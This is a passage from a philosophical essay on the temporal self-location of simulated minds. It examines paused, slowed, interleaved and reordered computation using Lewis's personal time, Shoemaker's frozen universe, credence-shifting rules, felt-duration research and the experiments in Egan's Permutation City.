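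A center with a single marked time has another limitation. The philosopher David Chalmers uses centers with an individual, a time and a place in his theory of meaning. Rinner (2025), in *Indexicals*, objects that this makes any two uses of "now" pick out the same marked time. This could be a problem for the counting subject. Suppose it thinks "now is the same time as now", and the operator pauses the machine for an hour between the two uses of "now". A center for the whole thought would give both words the same time, although they are an hour apart in external time. We could use a separate stage for each "now", but then no single stage would contain the whole thought.

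## Where is a subject in time while its process is paused or waiting its turn?

On the paused schedule, the operator saves the counting subject's state after "five", at 12:00:05, and resumes it an hour later. At 12:30 the subject is only a file on a disk. Does it have a center then?

One answer is that the subject is nowhere in time during the pause, because it has stages up to 12:00:05 and again from 13:00:05 but none in between. Another is that the state after "five" lasts an hour, so that one center stretches across the gap. Or we could count the file at 12:10 and the file at 12:30 as separate stages in exactly the same state, in which case the gap contains a great many identical centers.

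The stretched center is less strange than it sounds, because a digital computer always spends some time in each state before moving to the next. Each wait usually lasts far less than a millionth of a second, and a pause only makes one of them longer. It would be odd if the subject vanished during a long wait but not during a short one. But no thinking happens during either. Even a short thought takes many steps, so holding one state for an hour doesn't give the subject an hour-long experience of having just said "five".

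### Sleep, anaesthesia and belief

People in dreamless sleep go for hours without a thought, and nobody concludes that they have no position in time. Their hearts still beat, their food digests and their hair grows, so on Lewis's account their personal time keeps passing. Pausing a simulation is different because it stops the simulated person's heart as well as her thoughts. The closest counterpart to a sleeper would be a simulated person who sleeps while the machine keeps running.

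Under general anaesthesia, a patient's body carries on much as a sleeper's does. Anaesthesia may still look like a better match than sleep for a paused process, since patients often report that no time seemed to pass, but that is only what they notice afterward.

A better argument for centers in the gap comes from the theory of belief. On one common view, to believe something is roughly to be disposed to speak and act as if it were true when the occasion arises. A sleeping doctor still believes that penicillin kills bacteria, because she would say so if we woke her and asked. If sleepers have beliefs about their own positions, we need centers to model those beliefs, even in dreamless sleep. Similarly, if the operator resumed the run at 12:30, the subject would say "six" and give the time as six seconds past noon. So perhaps it believes throughout the gap that noon has only just passed, and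 this belief gets further from the time on outside clocks as the pause continues.

This stretches the idea of a disposition rather far. The doctor has in her head everything she needs to answer, and a loud noise is enough to wake her. A file in a drawer can't answer anything until someone loads it into a machine that can run it. If the operator halts the process but leaves it in memory, a single signal will restart it, which is closer to waking a sleeper. The dispositional view therefore supports centers in some pauses better than in others, but it doesn't determine which pauses are too deep to have one.

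Allowing centers in the gap makes little difference to the subject's own reasoning. Schwarz's *Belief update* gives an example about a coma that allows centers at which the patient is still unconscious. When she wakes up and wonders what day it is, she can rule them all out because she is awake. A subject wondering about the time can likewise rule out every center at which it is only a file. It therefore seems simplest to say that there are no centers in the gap.

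However, the operator might save the state halfway through the thought "it is now six seconds past noon". A single center for the whole thought would then have to cover the time before and after the pause. It would therefore be stretched across the pause after all, although the subject does nothing during it.

### Captain America and Wells's traveler

How long a pause lasts for the subject depends on what determines personal time. In the Marvel films, Captain America crashes into the Arctic in the 1940s, spends nearly seventy years encased in ice, and wakes up largely unchanged. If biological processes determine personal time, very little of it passes in the ice, and he is a time traveler by Lewis's definition. Wasserman objects that we wouldn't normally call this time travel.

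H. G. Wells's time traveler makes the problem harder. He too is present throughout his journey into the future, but he is conscious and sees the world outside speed up. An observer who looked into his machine would see a man in extreme slow motion, perhaps as still as Captain America. Yet we want to say that only Wells's character travels in time.

In a letter to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, Lewis remarks that cryogenic procedures slow different processes by different amounts and leave the fundamental atomic ones at their usual rates, so he was not sure that they create any discrepancy between personal and external time. Wasserman applies this to Captain America and the traveler in Wells's machine, whose cases may differ. Captain America's metabolism stops while his particles behave normally, whereas Wells's machine might slow every physical process in the traveler.

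No personal time passes for the subject during the pause. The simulated processes that make up its life all stop together, down to the smallest that the simulation includes, so the subject is more like Wells's traveler, slowed to a complete stop, than like Captain America. The atoms in the operator's disk do behave normally during the pause, as Captain America's did, but the hardware's own time was the wrong measure of the subject's life on the slow schedule, and it seems wrong here for the same reason.

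Lewis pictures a life as a streak through space and time. The life of Wells's time traveler is a stretched streak, and the life of a traveler who jumps instantly from one time to another is a broken one. If the gap contains no centers, the subject's mental life is broken in the same way. But the file exists throughout the hour, so the chain of causes from "five" to "six" is unbroken.

The unbroken chain matters for Marques's requirement that a time-travel journey take more than zero personal time. One case behind this requirement is a traveler who sets his machine for the moment of departure. The onboard computer reports a successful trip, but all the clocks inside and outside the machine agree. Lewis's definition implies that no time travel took place, which Marques suspects is a mistake. If every journey takes at least a few milliseconds of personal time, a good enough clock would reveal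 a discrepancy and the trip would count as time travel. Marques distinguishes such journeys from "temporal teleportation", a leap without intermediate stages.

A pause takes the subject no personal time, so it fails this requirement. But the argument about faster-than-light signals doesn't apply to a pause, because the disk preserves the result of "five" for an hour before the machine uses it. Marques may be right not to call the pause time travel, but physics gives no reason to deny that it takes zero personal time.

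### A pause of everything

By the operator's clock, the pause lasted an hour. Would there still be a pause if that clock, and everything else, had stopped too? In *Time Without Change*, Shoemaker (1969) imagines a universe with three regions, each of which freezes from time to time for exactly a year. During a freeze, nothing in the region moves, grows or decays, as far as observers elsewhere can tell. A glass of beer poured just before the freeze still has its foam a year later. A man frozen mid-sentence finishes it when the freeze ends, and neither he nor his listeners notice an interruption. Of the people in the frozen region, only those who were looking into another region see anything odd, because saplings there seem to turn into trees in an instant.

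Aristotle thought there is no time without change. He mentions the fabled people who slept among the heroes in Sardinia and, on waking, joined the earlier "now" to the later one because they hadn't noticed the interval. Shoemaker accepts that nobody can notice an interval in which nothing changes while it is happening, but he argues that people could still have good reasons to believe one had occurred.

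Suppose the inhabitants find that the first region freezes every third year, the second every fourth and the third every fifth. They also observe that two regions freeze together whenever their schedules coincide, as the first two do every twelfth year. All three should then freeze together every sixtieth year. Nobody sees this happen, but the freezes before and after fit the pattern, so the inhabitants have evidence that a year passed in which nothing changed.

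They could instead suppose that all three regions skip their freezes in the sixtieth year. Shoemaker replies that this theory is more complicated and that further evidence could count against it. For example, freezes might vary in length, and people might move sluggishly before each one, with longer sluggish spells before longer freezes. Suppose the spells before a triple freeze indicated freezes of seven months, but the freezes could have lasted more than four months only if all three regions were frozen at once for a time. Defenders of the rival theory would then have to invent another exception.

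It is harder to explain how a total freeze could end. The universe is in the same state at the last instant of the freeze as at the first, so if that state were enough to restart change, change would have restarted immediately. Shoemaker suggests that the universe might restart because it has been in that state for a whole year. He admits that we would never accept such an explanation in our own world. If something exploded whenever it had been red for an hour, we would look for a hidden fuse. But he sees no conceptual reason why the inhabitants of a very different world couldn't accept such an explanation.

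A paused simulation doesn't have this problem, because it is only a local freeze. Everything in the simulated room stops, but the operator outside can time the pause with a clock and end it with a command. If the whole universe stopped, we could infer the pause's length only from indirect evidence like Shoemaker's. Anyone who sides with Aristotle would say that no time passed, in which case there is no gap on which the three answers could differ.

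Shoemaker also considers the skeptical worry that, if changeless intervals are possible, billions of years might have passed since lunch without our knowing. He answers that the simplest theory of what we observe contains no such intervals. A subject that knows it is running on a computer can't rely on this answer in the same way, since operators pause programs all the time, so it needs to take possible pauses into account.

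### What to believe at "six"

Suppose that when the subject says "five", it knows the external time is 12:00:05. It also knows that the operator is about to toss a fair coin and will pause the run for an hour if the coin lands tails. The subject then says "six", but has no evidence of whether the run was paused. What time should it think it is?

Before the toss, it gives probability 1/2 to a world with a pause and 1/2 to a world without one, and in both worlds it is now 12:00:05. Its next stage comes at 12:00:06 in the world without a pause and at 13:00:06 in the world with one. It should move each half of its credence to the next stage in that world. Nothing it experiences at "six" favors either world, so it should now give 1/2 to 12:00:06 and 1/2 to 13:00:06. (This assumes that an idle hour doesn't add credence merely by being long.)

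In *Belief update across fission*, Schwarz (2015) defends the general method. An agent first shifts the probability of each possible position to the next position on the same path. It then conditions on its new evidence by ruling out the positions that the evidence contradicts and rescaling the rest to add up to one. The size of the shift depends on what the agent thought might happen, not on what actually happened. Someone who falls asleep not knowing whether she will wake before or after midnight should still be unsure which it is when she wakes.

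Schwarz's earlier paper, *Changing minds in a changing world*, describes the shift as moving each center "forward to the next point where information arrives". For the paused subject, that point comes after the gap, so the rule can handle the pause without using any center inside it.

We can also write the result as a formula for external time. Let *P*(*t*) be the subject's credence at one count that the external time is *t*. Let *s* be the external time that the machine needs to get from one count to the next without a pause, and let *q*(*g*) be the probability of a gap of length *g* on the way. At the next count, the subject's credence that the time is *t*′ should be

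*P*′(*t*′) = Σ *P*(*t*′ − *s* − *g*) · *q*(*g*),

where the sum covers every possible gap *g*, including zero. In words, the subject considers each way of arriving at *t*′ and adds up the probabilities. For example, suppose it is unsure at "five" whether the time is 12:00:05 or 13:00:05, with probability 1/2 each, and the coin again decides whether there is a one-hour pause. At "six" it could be 13:00:06 either because the subject started at the earlier time and the operator paused it, or because it started at the later time and the operator didn't. Each has probability 1/4, so 13:00:06 gets 1/2, while 12:00:06 and 14:00:06 get 1/4 each.

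In *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, Spohn (2017) proposes a rule of the same form. He assumes that uncertainty about how much time has passed is independent of uncertainty about what time it was before, and concedes that he can offer little support for this. The assumption can easily be false for pauses. Suppose the operator tosses the coin only between noon and one. Then the subject in the last example can be paused only if the time was 12:00:05, and its credence in 13:00:06 should be 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. To allow for this, we replace *q*(*g*) with the probability of the gap given the earlier time.

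If the subject gets evidence about the time, it should shift first and condition afterward. Spohn recommends this order because otherwise the shift would bring back uncertainty that the evidence had just removed. In the example with three possible times, suppose the subject hears at "six" that it is after one o'clock. This rules out 12:00:06, and the remaining credences of 1/2 and 1/4 become 2/3 and 1/3.

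Spohn and Schwarz disagree about where the probabilities for a gap's length should come from. Spohn takes them from the agent's inner sense of time, and doesn't think a poor sense of time is irrational. Schwarz objects with the example of a coma patient. Before treatment, she is 90% confident that the doctors will wake her after a week and 10% confident that they will wake her after a day. She knows that when she wakes, it will feel as if only a day or two has passed. Going by her sense of time, she would then be 90% confident that one day has passed and 1% confident that a week has.

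If she uses these figures for the shift, the week-long coma gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the one-day coma gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After she rules out the positions where she is still unconscious, she is about 91% confident that only a day has passed. But she expected to have this feeling in either case, so it shouldn't change her mind. Schwarz concludes that her earlier opinions about the length of the coma should determine the shift, and that she should remain 90% confident that a week has passed.

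The paused subject is an extreme version of this patient. Whether or not the operator pauses it, its inner sense at "six" will indicate that one second has passed since "five". If the subject relied on this sense, it would become certain that there had been no pause, even though it knew all along that the sense would indicate the same thing either way. Spohn's formula can still give the right answer, but only if the probabilities in it come from what the subject believed about the operator.

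Not everyone accepts rules for how beliefs should change over time. Schwarz writes in *Dynamic rationality* that he and Christopher Meacham independently proposed the same rule, but that he doubts they have convinced anyone, because most philosophers seem to think that only present evidence matters. Someone who considers only present evidence could also arrive at 1/2 for the coin, because at "six" the subject remembers the operator's plan and its evidence doesn't favor heads or tails.

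Possible pauses can add up over a longer run. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin after each of the first nine counts and pauses for an hour on every tails. At "ten", the probability that the pauses total *k* hours is the number of ways to get *k* tails in nine tosses, divided by 512. The most likely totals are four and five hours, with a probability of about 25% each. The chance that the subject's simulated clock still matches the clocks outside is 1 in 512, though the count will have seemed perfectly regular to the subject.

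### Taking turns on one machine

The same rule applies to the interleaved schedule, in which the counting subject is paused nine times, for one second each, while the machine runs another subject. If at noon the subject assigns probability 1/2 to being alone on the machine and 1/2 to the interleaved schedule, then when it counts "ten" it should assign probability 1/2 to the time being 12:00:10 and 1/2 to it being 12:00:19.

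Computers usually switch between programs much faster than this. If each turn lasts ten milliseconds, a thought that needs half a second of computing takes fifty turns, with a wait after each, and is spread over about a second. A center for the whole thought then has dozens of gaps. If the other subject has a thought during the same second, the two centers cover the same stretch of external time on the same machine, although the machine never works on both at once.

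The machine can't be what makes a slice of computing part of one subject's life rather than the other's, because both subjects share it. Closeness in time can't be either, since the slices just before and after usually belong to the other subject. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, imagines a creature made by stitching together one-second segments from many different agents in random order, and remarks that we wouldn't recognize it as an agent. Someone who read the interleaved machine's activity straight through would find something similar, with each second of one subject's counting followed by a second of the other's life.

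We can reconstruct two ordinary lives by following the saved states. At the end of each turn, the machine stores the current subject's state and loads the state it last stored for the other. Each slice therefore continues from an earlier slice of the same subject, with the same memories and intentions. The machine's labels for the programs don't matter in themselves. If a fault swapped the two labels but left the states alone, each subject would carry on under the other's label.

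However, causal dependence alone isn't quite enough to tell which slices belong to which subject. If the two subjects talk to each other, what one says in its slice affects what the other thinks in the next. The same happens when two people talk, and we don't take them for one person. But a slice inherits nearly everything, including memories and any half-finished sentence, from its own subject's last state, and only a remark or two from the other's. Lewis used this mixture of causal links and mental continuity to define a person, and it can sort the slices as long as the two subjects remain reasonably separate.

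### One step for two subjects

Sometimes two programs need the same result, and the machine saves effort by computing it once. Suppose both subjects need the product of the same two numbers, one while saying "five" and the other while saying "nine". The single multiplication is then part of both lives, with one external time and a place in each subject's personal time. This seems harmless, because a multiplication is far too small to be a stage with beliefs of its own.

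Two copies restarted from one saved file could also share a larger portion of their runs. If the operator notices that both runs will be identical until "eight", they could save electricity by running the computation once up to that point and then copying the result to both machines. The original arrangement has two "six" stages, but this one has a single "six" stage that leads to two later "nine" stages. As with the shared "five" before an ordinary split, it seems best to assign the shared stage a single center with two successors.

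Schwarz (2015) describes a case with a similar structure. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, and overnight a machine scans and destroys his body and builds copies of him on two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Schwarz argues that we can ask how the copies' beliefs should relate to Fred's without deciding whether either copy is Fred. The same holds here. At "six" the subject has nothing to be uncertain about, since it will continue on both machines, but at "nine" there are two stages, and each can wonder which machine it is on.

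## Does a subject's time run faster on a faster machine?

On the slow schedule, nobody pauses the counting subject, but the machine takes a thousand times longer to execute each step. The claim that the subject's time runs slowly there, and would run faster on a faster machine, could mean several things because a run involves at least four quantities: the external seconds it takes, the number of steps the machine executes, the model seconds that pass in the simulated room, and the felt duration, or how long the count feels to the subject.

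### Seconds, steps and model time

The first three are easy to calculate. Let *h* be the model time that one step covers, in seconds, and let *f* be the number of steps the machine executes per external second. A run of *N* steps then covers *Nh* model seconds and takes *N*/*f* external seconds, so the simulation runs at *hf* model seconds per external second.

Suppose one step normally covers a millisecond of model time. The table compares four runs of the whole count, from noon to "ten". One uses the steady schedule, one uses the slow schedule, and the other two use a time step of a tenth of a millisecond.

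| Run | Model seconds per step (*h*) | Steps per external second (*f*) | Steps | Model seconds | External seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow | 0.001 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Finer steps, same machine as steady | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Finer steps, machine ten times faster | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

The steady and slow runs differ only in external seconds. A finer time step multiplies the number of steps by ten without adding model time. In the last row, the machine is ten times faster, but the subject counts no faster than on the steady schedule because all the extra computing power is used for precision.

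### Which quantity measures personal time?

For a subject with a simulated body, the regularities Lewis uses to define personal time support identifying it with model time. A simulated meal that takes four hours of model time to digest on one machine takes four hours of model time on any other. Measured in external time, digestion would take four hours on the steady schedule and more than five months on the slow one. Measured in steps, it would take ten times as long if the programmer made the time step ten times shorter.

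But model time is only a guide to personal time. At each step, a simple program calculates each variable's rate of change, multiplies it by the time step *h*, and adds the result to the variable. If the programmer doubles every rate and halves *h*, the products stay the same, so the machine goes through exactly the same states, apart from its record of model time. The subject still counts to ten and the clock on the simulated wall still shows ten seconds past noon, but the program records only five seconds. The subject's life is unchanged, so its personal time is still ten seconds.

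The regularities can also conflict. If the programmer doubles only the rates in the simulated brain, the subject might have twenty seconds' worth of thoughts while its stomach does ten seconds' worth of digesting. If we want to use personal time to model beliefs, the thoughts probably matter more.

A mind without a body, such as a program that thinks about mathematics and has no simulated room or clock, would have only its thoughts to judge time by. Counting computational steps measures its time as poorly as it does for a simulated body, and counting thoughts isn't much better. Mogensen (2025) suggests in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that the more two minds differ, the less certain we can be that there is a common measure of how much thinking they do. He compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

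Discrete frames, like those of a film, would be a more natural unit, and there is some evidence that human experience comes in frames. In an experiment described by Mogensen, Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts canceled out in what people saw if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two canceled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that a frame ended between the last two. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme measures felt duration by the number of frames. Not everyone finds the evidence for frames persuasive, however. Mogensen also argues that nothing in the nature of consciousness requires them, so a mind with continuous experience might have no frames to count.

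Perhaps events in the mathematical mind have an order, but their durations are only partly defined. If the mind repeatedly checks its goal, for example, we could measure its other activities by counting the checks that occur during them. A second recurring activity might confirm the measurement if it always occurred the same number of times per check. If that number changed, there might be no fact about which of the two activities was regular.

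### How long does it feel?

Felt duration is more than a belief about how much time has passed. Mogensen points out that someone who was in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it was five. Psychologists try to measure the feeling by asking people how fast time seemed to pass. He reports that for sounds of up to half a minute, the answers are unrelated to people's estimates of how long the sound lasted.

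In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) considers a rock climber whose fall takes one second but seems to take perhaps ten. Phillips wants to keep the natural idea that an experience lasts as long as the event it seems to present. But if the climber's experience lasted ten seconds, it would go on for nine seconds after she hit the ground. He avoids this result by arguing that we perceive durations not in absolute terms but relative to one another and to the thinking, imagining and remembering that we do at the same time. The climber has far more thoughts than usual in one second, so the fall seems long, though her experience of it lasts only a second.

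Interviews by Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti support Phillips. Of the people who had believed they were about to die, 78% reported that time passed differently, nearly always more slowly, and 68% reported that their thoughts sped up. Phillips stresses that survivors mentioned the two almost together. Their remarks about fast thoughts would be hard to explain if they had perceived the world as slow in absolute terms.

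On this account, the slow schedule doesn't change how long the count feels, because the subject's thoughts slow down together with everything in the simulated room. Phillips likewise thinks that the inhabitants of Speeded-Up Earth, a planet where everything happens twice as fast as here, would experience durations just as we do. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who introduced the example, used it to argue the opposite. But if only the simulated brain ran twice as fast, the subject would fit twice as much thought between two ticks of the clock on the wall, and the room would seem slow.

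Lee (2013), in the draft paper *Subjective Duration*, objects that conscious thinking doesn't produce a sense of duration by itself. Something in the mind has to register how much thinking has gone on and use that amount as a clock. This seems right, and it means the mathematical mind might think a great deal and have no sense of time. The objection doesn't change the conclusion about the slow schedule, because any such clock would be part of the computation and would slow down with the rest.

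Lee also doubts that a stretch of experience has any felt length of its own. If it did, an illusion that stretched one part of someone's experience should stretch everything else they experience at that moment. But when an unusual sound in a series seems to last longer than it does, a light flickering at the same time doesn't appear to flicker more slowly. Felt length can't be the amount of information passing through the mind either, since closing one's eyes removes much of that information without making time seem to speed up. Lee proposes instead that each brief moment of experience presents events as having certain durations. It can also present an impression of how long an experience has been going on.

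Lee accepts the uncomfortable consequence that five minutes of constant pain and fifteen minutes of it can have no intrinsic difference in how they feel, because they can match moment for moment. They differ only in the impressions people have when they look back, and those impressions may change later or never form. If Lee is right, felt duration doesn't accumulate during a run as steps and seconds do. When the subject reaches "ten", it has the same impression of how long it has been counting on the slow machine as on the steady one.

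### A test in free fall

If time slowed in an emergency as it does in a slow-motion film, people should see more detail in fast events. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested this in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* by dropping volunteers backward from a tower into a net. The 31-meter fall took 2.49 seconds.

Each volunteer wore a wrist display that alternated a number with its negative image. People can read the number when the images alternate slowly, but at high rates the two fuse into a uniform field. Before the fall, the experimenters shortened the period of alternation by 6 milliseconds at a time until the volunteer could no longer read the number. The average threshold was 47.4 milliseconds for thirteen people tested by day and 33.4 milliseconds for seven tested at night. For the fall, they set the period 6 milliseconds shorter than each person's threshold.

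Seven volunteers also used a stopwatch to show how long they thought the fall took. Their estimates averaged 2.17 seconds when they had watched someone else fall and imagined doing it themselves, and 2.96 seconds, or 36% longer, after their own fall. If their vision had sharpened by the same proportion, the average daytime threshold would have dropped to about 35 milliseconds, below the display's 41. Stetson and colleagues calculated that volunteers should then score 79% for reading the digits. They scored far lower, and no better than people who did the test on the ground.

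The researchers conclude that the slowing happens in memory. They suggest that a frightening event seems longer afterward because it leaves richer memories. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that people can give longer estimates without having sharper vision. Phillips doesn't expect sharper vision, because on his account only thinking speeds up, and the experimenters didn't measure how fast the volunteers were thinking. The 36% figure is less secure than the result about vision, because it comes from seven people and compares imagining a fall with remembering one, and those estimates might differ even without fear.

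Later findings on fear and duration are mixed. *The mind's clock in sport*, a review, describes novice skydivers who estimated that their jump lasted longer the more afraid they had been, and shorter the more excited they had been. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat*, a study of 37 people, time felt slower to those with stronger bodily arousal, but arousal didn't predict their estimates of how long the episode lasted. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports the result given in its title. According to the review *State-Dependent Distortions of Short-Range Internal Timing*, people under acute stress overestimate intervals in some experiments and underestimate them in others. These findings fit the view of Stetson and colleagues that our sense of time has several parts, which can change separately, though they don't bear directly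 on sharpness of vision.

### Is a slower pain a longer pain?

The choice of measure could matter a great deal for welfare. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds could have far more welfare than humans, partly because they could experience so much in a short external time. Mogensen doubts that felt duration matters in this way. If Phillips is right about what felt duration is, a pain feels longer when the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to events, and Mogensen sees no reason why that alone should make the pain worse. The alternative is to use the pain's objective duration, which he identifies with the sufferer's proper time.

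Many people resist this conclusion because of cases like the slow schedule. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record all of Simone's neural activity throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Every run produces the same experiences, and she can never tell how fast the machine is running, so it seems that her pains must be equally bad in every run.

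Mogensen replies that two experiences can match at every moment and still differ in how bad they are. Suppose one mind feels a constant pain for one second and another feels it for two, and neither remembers anything beyond the last few milliseconds. The second pain is surely worse, even though we can pair each moment *t* of the first with the moment 2*t* of the second, and neither mind could tell which of the two moments it was experiencing.

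The example shows that two pains can match moment by moment without being equally bad, but it doesn't show that a slower simulation is worse. Simulating two seconds of pain takes twice as many steps as simulating one second and covers twice as much model time, whereas slowing the machine adds neither steps nor model time. Someone who measures pain in model time can therefore agree with Mogensen about the two pains and still hold that Simone's pains are equally bad at every speed.

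Another argument that Simone's runs are equally bad is that they all carry out the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a sequence of states but no durations. Mogensen answers that this model is incomplete because real experience unfolds in time. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that speed could matter.

A reader of Mogensen's online summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, raises a more practical objection. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between bursts of activity but doesn't slow the signals inside the processor. The reader thinks that such a wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. Each wait is in effect a very short pause. If holding one state for an hour doesn't produce an hour of experience, a slow run made up of quick steps and long waits shouldn't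 contain more pain than a fast one.

### Measuring one's own speed

Simone's simulations can't notice their speed because nothing in them depends on it. If *F* is the rule that produces the next state, applying *F* to the initial state *n* times gives the state after *n* steps. The number of steps per external second doesn't appear in this calculation, so every memory, clock reading and suspicion is the same at any speed.

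Changing the speed halfway through the count makes no difference, since the subject's memory of the earlier tempo is part of the state too. Phillips, crediting Lee, remarks that gradually speeding up someone who stays conscious needs more careful thought. With a program, we can at least be sure that a gradual change would leave every report the same, but that doesn't settle whether the experience could change.

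The change of speed has to be uniform. If only the part of the program that handles vision slowed down, the other parts would receive its results late, and the subject might notice. The computation also has to run without any input from outside, including readings from the machine's own clock.

Suppose the operator lets a flash of light into the simulated room every hour, on the hour. On the slow schedule, an hour outside takes 3.6 seconds in the room, so the subject sees one flash between "three" and "four" and another just after "seven". If the subject knows the flashes are an hour apart, it can divide 3.6 by 3,600 and find that its speed is 0.001. In general, if signals leave *T* external seconds apart and arrive *m* model seconds apart, the speed is *m*/*T*, provided every signal takes equally long to arrive.

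The wrist display from the free-fall experiment would also work. A simulated person who ran ten times faster than a human, and watched the display through a fast enough camera, should be able to read numbers that alternate at ten times the fastest rate we can read. A Copy in Egan's novel that didn't know its speed could also find it by slowing a recording of a familiar voice until it sounded right. The novel's four-octave replay slows the original's speech 2⁴ = 16 times, which leaves it about a semitone too high for a Copy that runs seventeen times slower than a brain.

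These methods measure only the ratio between the subject's speed and the outside world's. The flashes would look the same if the subject ran at normal speed and the world outside ran a thousand times faster. Accident survivors can similarly describe either a slow world or a fast mind, and on reflection they know that their minds changed. The subject likewise needs background knowledge, such as how computers work, to conclude that its machine is slow.

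A subject that relies on outside signals can also miss a pause. Suppose the operator sends a pulse every external second on the paused schedule, and the machine discards any pulse that arrives during the pause. The subject receives one pulse per model second before and after the pause, so it concludes that its speed has been 1 all along. If the pulses are numbered, it receives number 5 and then number 3,606, and can work out that 3,601 seconds passed outside while it counted from "five" to "six". But it still has to trust the numbers, because the operator could renumber the pulses to make the paused run look steady.

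## Can the steps of a mind be computed out of order?

The machine still computes each state from the one before on the paused, slow and interleaved schedules. The reordered schedule, on which "six" to "ten" arise before "one" to "five", is a simplified version of some experiments in *Permutation City*. In Egan's novel, Paul Durham has himself scanned and runs the resulting Copy in increasingly strange ways to see whether it notices.

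### Durham's experiments

In every trial, the Copy counts to ten at what it judges to be one count per second. Durham also runs a second Copy as a control, which has the same sensations but is computed in the ordinary way. He doesn't tell either Copy which one it is.

In the first experiment, Durham varies how often the machine produces a complete description of the Copy's brain, normally once for every millisecond of model time. Over eleven trials he stretches the interval to ten seconds, so that the whole count falls between one complete description and the next. The Copy feels queasy about the procedure but otherwise notices nothing. During the last trial it prods a cut on its arm, which stings, and it wonders where the pain is coming from, since the next complete description will contain only a memory of it. The equations are too complicated to solve in one step, so the machine has to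 calculate and discard many partial results. The Copy thinks these may imply the missing events even though they don't represent them directly.

Afterward the Copy complains that two ways of solving the same equations must give the same result. Durham agrees, and writes (1 + 2) + 3 = 1 + (2 + 3) on the screen.

In the second experiment, the interval is a millisecond again, so the count consists of 10,000 states, but Durham changes the order in which they arise. The table shows what each trial could look like, with the states numbered by model time.

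| Trial | Order in which the states arise |
|---|---|
| Reverse | 10,000, 9,999, 9,998, … |
| Odd, then even | 1, 3, 5, … 9,999, then 2, 4, 6, … |
| Every tenth state, in ten sets | 1, 11, 21, … then 2, 12, 22, … |
| Every twentieth state, in twenty sets | 1, 21, 41, … then 2, 22, 42, … |
| Every hundredth state, in a hundred sets | 1, 101, 201, … then 2, 102, 202, … |
| Pseudo-random | 7,301, 12, 4,988, … |

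The count seems normal to the Copy every time. It then asks Durham to count live while he scrambles its states. Durham replies that this is impossible. To produce a late state early, the machine would need the Copy's memory of hearing him say "three" before he had said it, so they use a recording instead.

The Copy wonders whether it is entitled to its own time, as an astronaut travelling close to the speed of light is. It decides the comparison fails, because relativity can stretch one observer's time relative to another's but can't divide it into pieces and reorder them.

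Later the Copy draws a bolder conclusion, that only the pattern of its states matters and cause and effect are irrelevant. In an ordinary run, what the Copy thinks at one moment causes what it thinks at the next. In the scrambled trials, the machine computed its states in an order like DBCEA, yet the Copy experienced them as ABCDE. This leads the Copy to the dust theory, on which the states of a mind need no causal link. The argument has two premises: that the Copy's experience really was normal during the scrambled trials, and that its states didn't depend on one another in the usual order.

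The evidence for the first premise is the Copy's own report, which is worthless here because the Copy would remember an unbroken count and say that it felt normal even if it had felt nothing during the trial. Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing, since the initial state determines the final one however the machine computes it. He says that Durham and the Copies want to go through the trials anyway, in case something surprises them, and admits that this is arguably irrational. But a surprise would only show that somebody had made a programming error.

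### Skipping ahead

The problem with the second premise is that the machine may not be able to get the late states without first computing the ones in between. Egan doubts that it could, but says he ignored this because the idea was already complicated enough for readers. In *Dust*, the computer scientist Susan Stepney calls the difficulty computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method finds its outcome with much less work than going through it step by step. Adding three to a number a million times is reducible, because we can add three million at once. Stepney doesn't believe that anyone could calculate the Copy's final state, complete with memories of counting, without calculating the states that gave it those memories. She calls this a minor quibble, since the dust theory could be true however Durham came to think of it. The objection is more serious for the Copy's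 argument, which relies on the trials having happened as described.

It would be hard to prove that a simulated brain is irreducible. Even if it is, irreducibility only limits how little work a method can take. It does not rule out a method that takes as long as the ordinary simulation but goes through quite different states. Durham would need such a method, and neither he nor Egan has one.

Durham's sum suggests a way to do some of the later work first. Let *F* be the rule that takes the subject from one count to the next. We could combine the last five applications of *F* into a single rule *G* before the subject has said "one", and apply *G* once the state for "five" is ready. If *F* doubled a number, *G* would multiply it by 32. Such a formula is unlikely to exist for a simulated person, and a table of *G* would need an entry for every possible state. A state of only 300 bits has about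 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even with the table, the machine couldn't look up the state for "ten" until it had computed the state for "five".

The Hashlife algorithm does something similar for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbors, so influence spreads by at most one cell per generation. An 8-by-8 block therefore determines its central 4-by-4 square two generations later, whatever surrounds the block. Hashlife stores this result and reuses it whenever the same block appears again, anywhere on the grid. It then combines small blocks into larger ones, whose centers it can compute further ahead. On very repetitive patterns, it can jump ahead billions of generations.

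A reader named Jack Boyce told Egan about Hashlife, but Egan doubts that it would help a Copy. Some pattern in the Game of Life can imitate any computation, so one could in principle simulate a person there. However, Hashlife doesn't speed up all patterns equally, and those that carry out complex computations are unlikely to benefit. Hashlife also has to work out each block's future once before it can look it up, so its leaps depend on earlier computation. (Whether looking up a stored state counts as running the subject at all is a separate question.)

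Working backward from a late state is also hard, because different earlier states can lead to the same later one. An empty grid in the Game of Life may have been empty a generation ago, or it may have held a single live cell that died for lack of neighbors. The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out the same ambiguity to Egan about another part of the plot, where Durham hopes to trace a simulated world back to a unique beginning.

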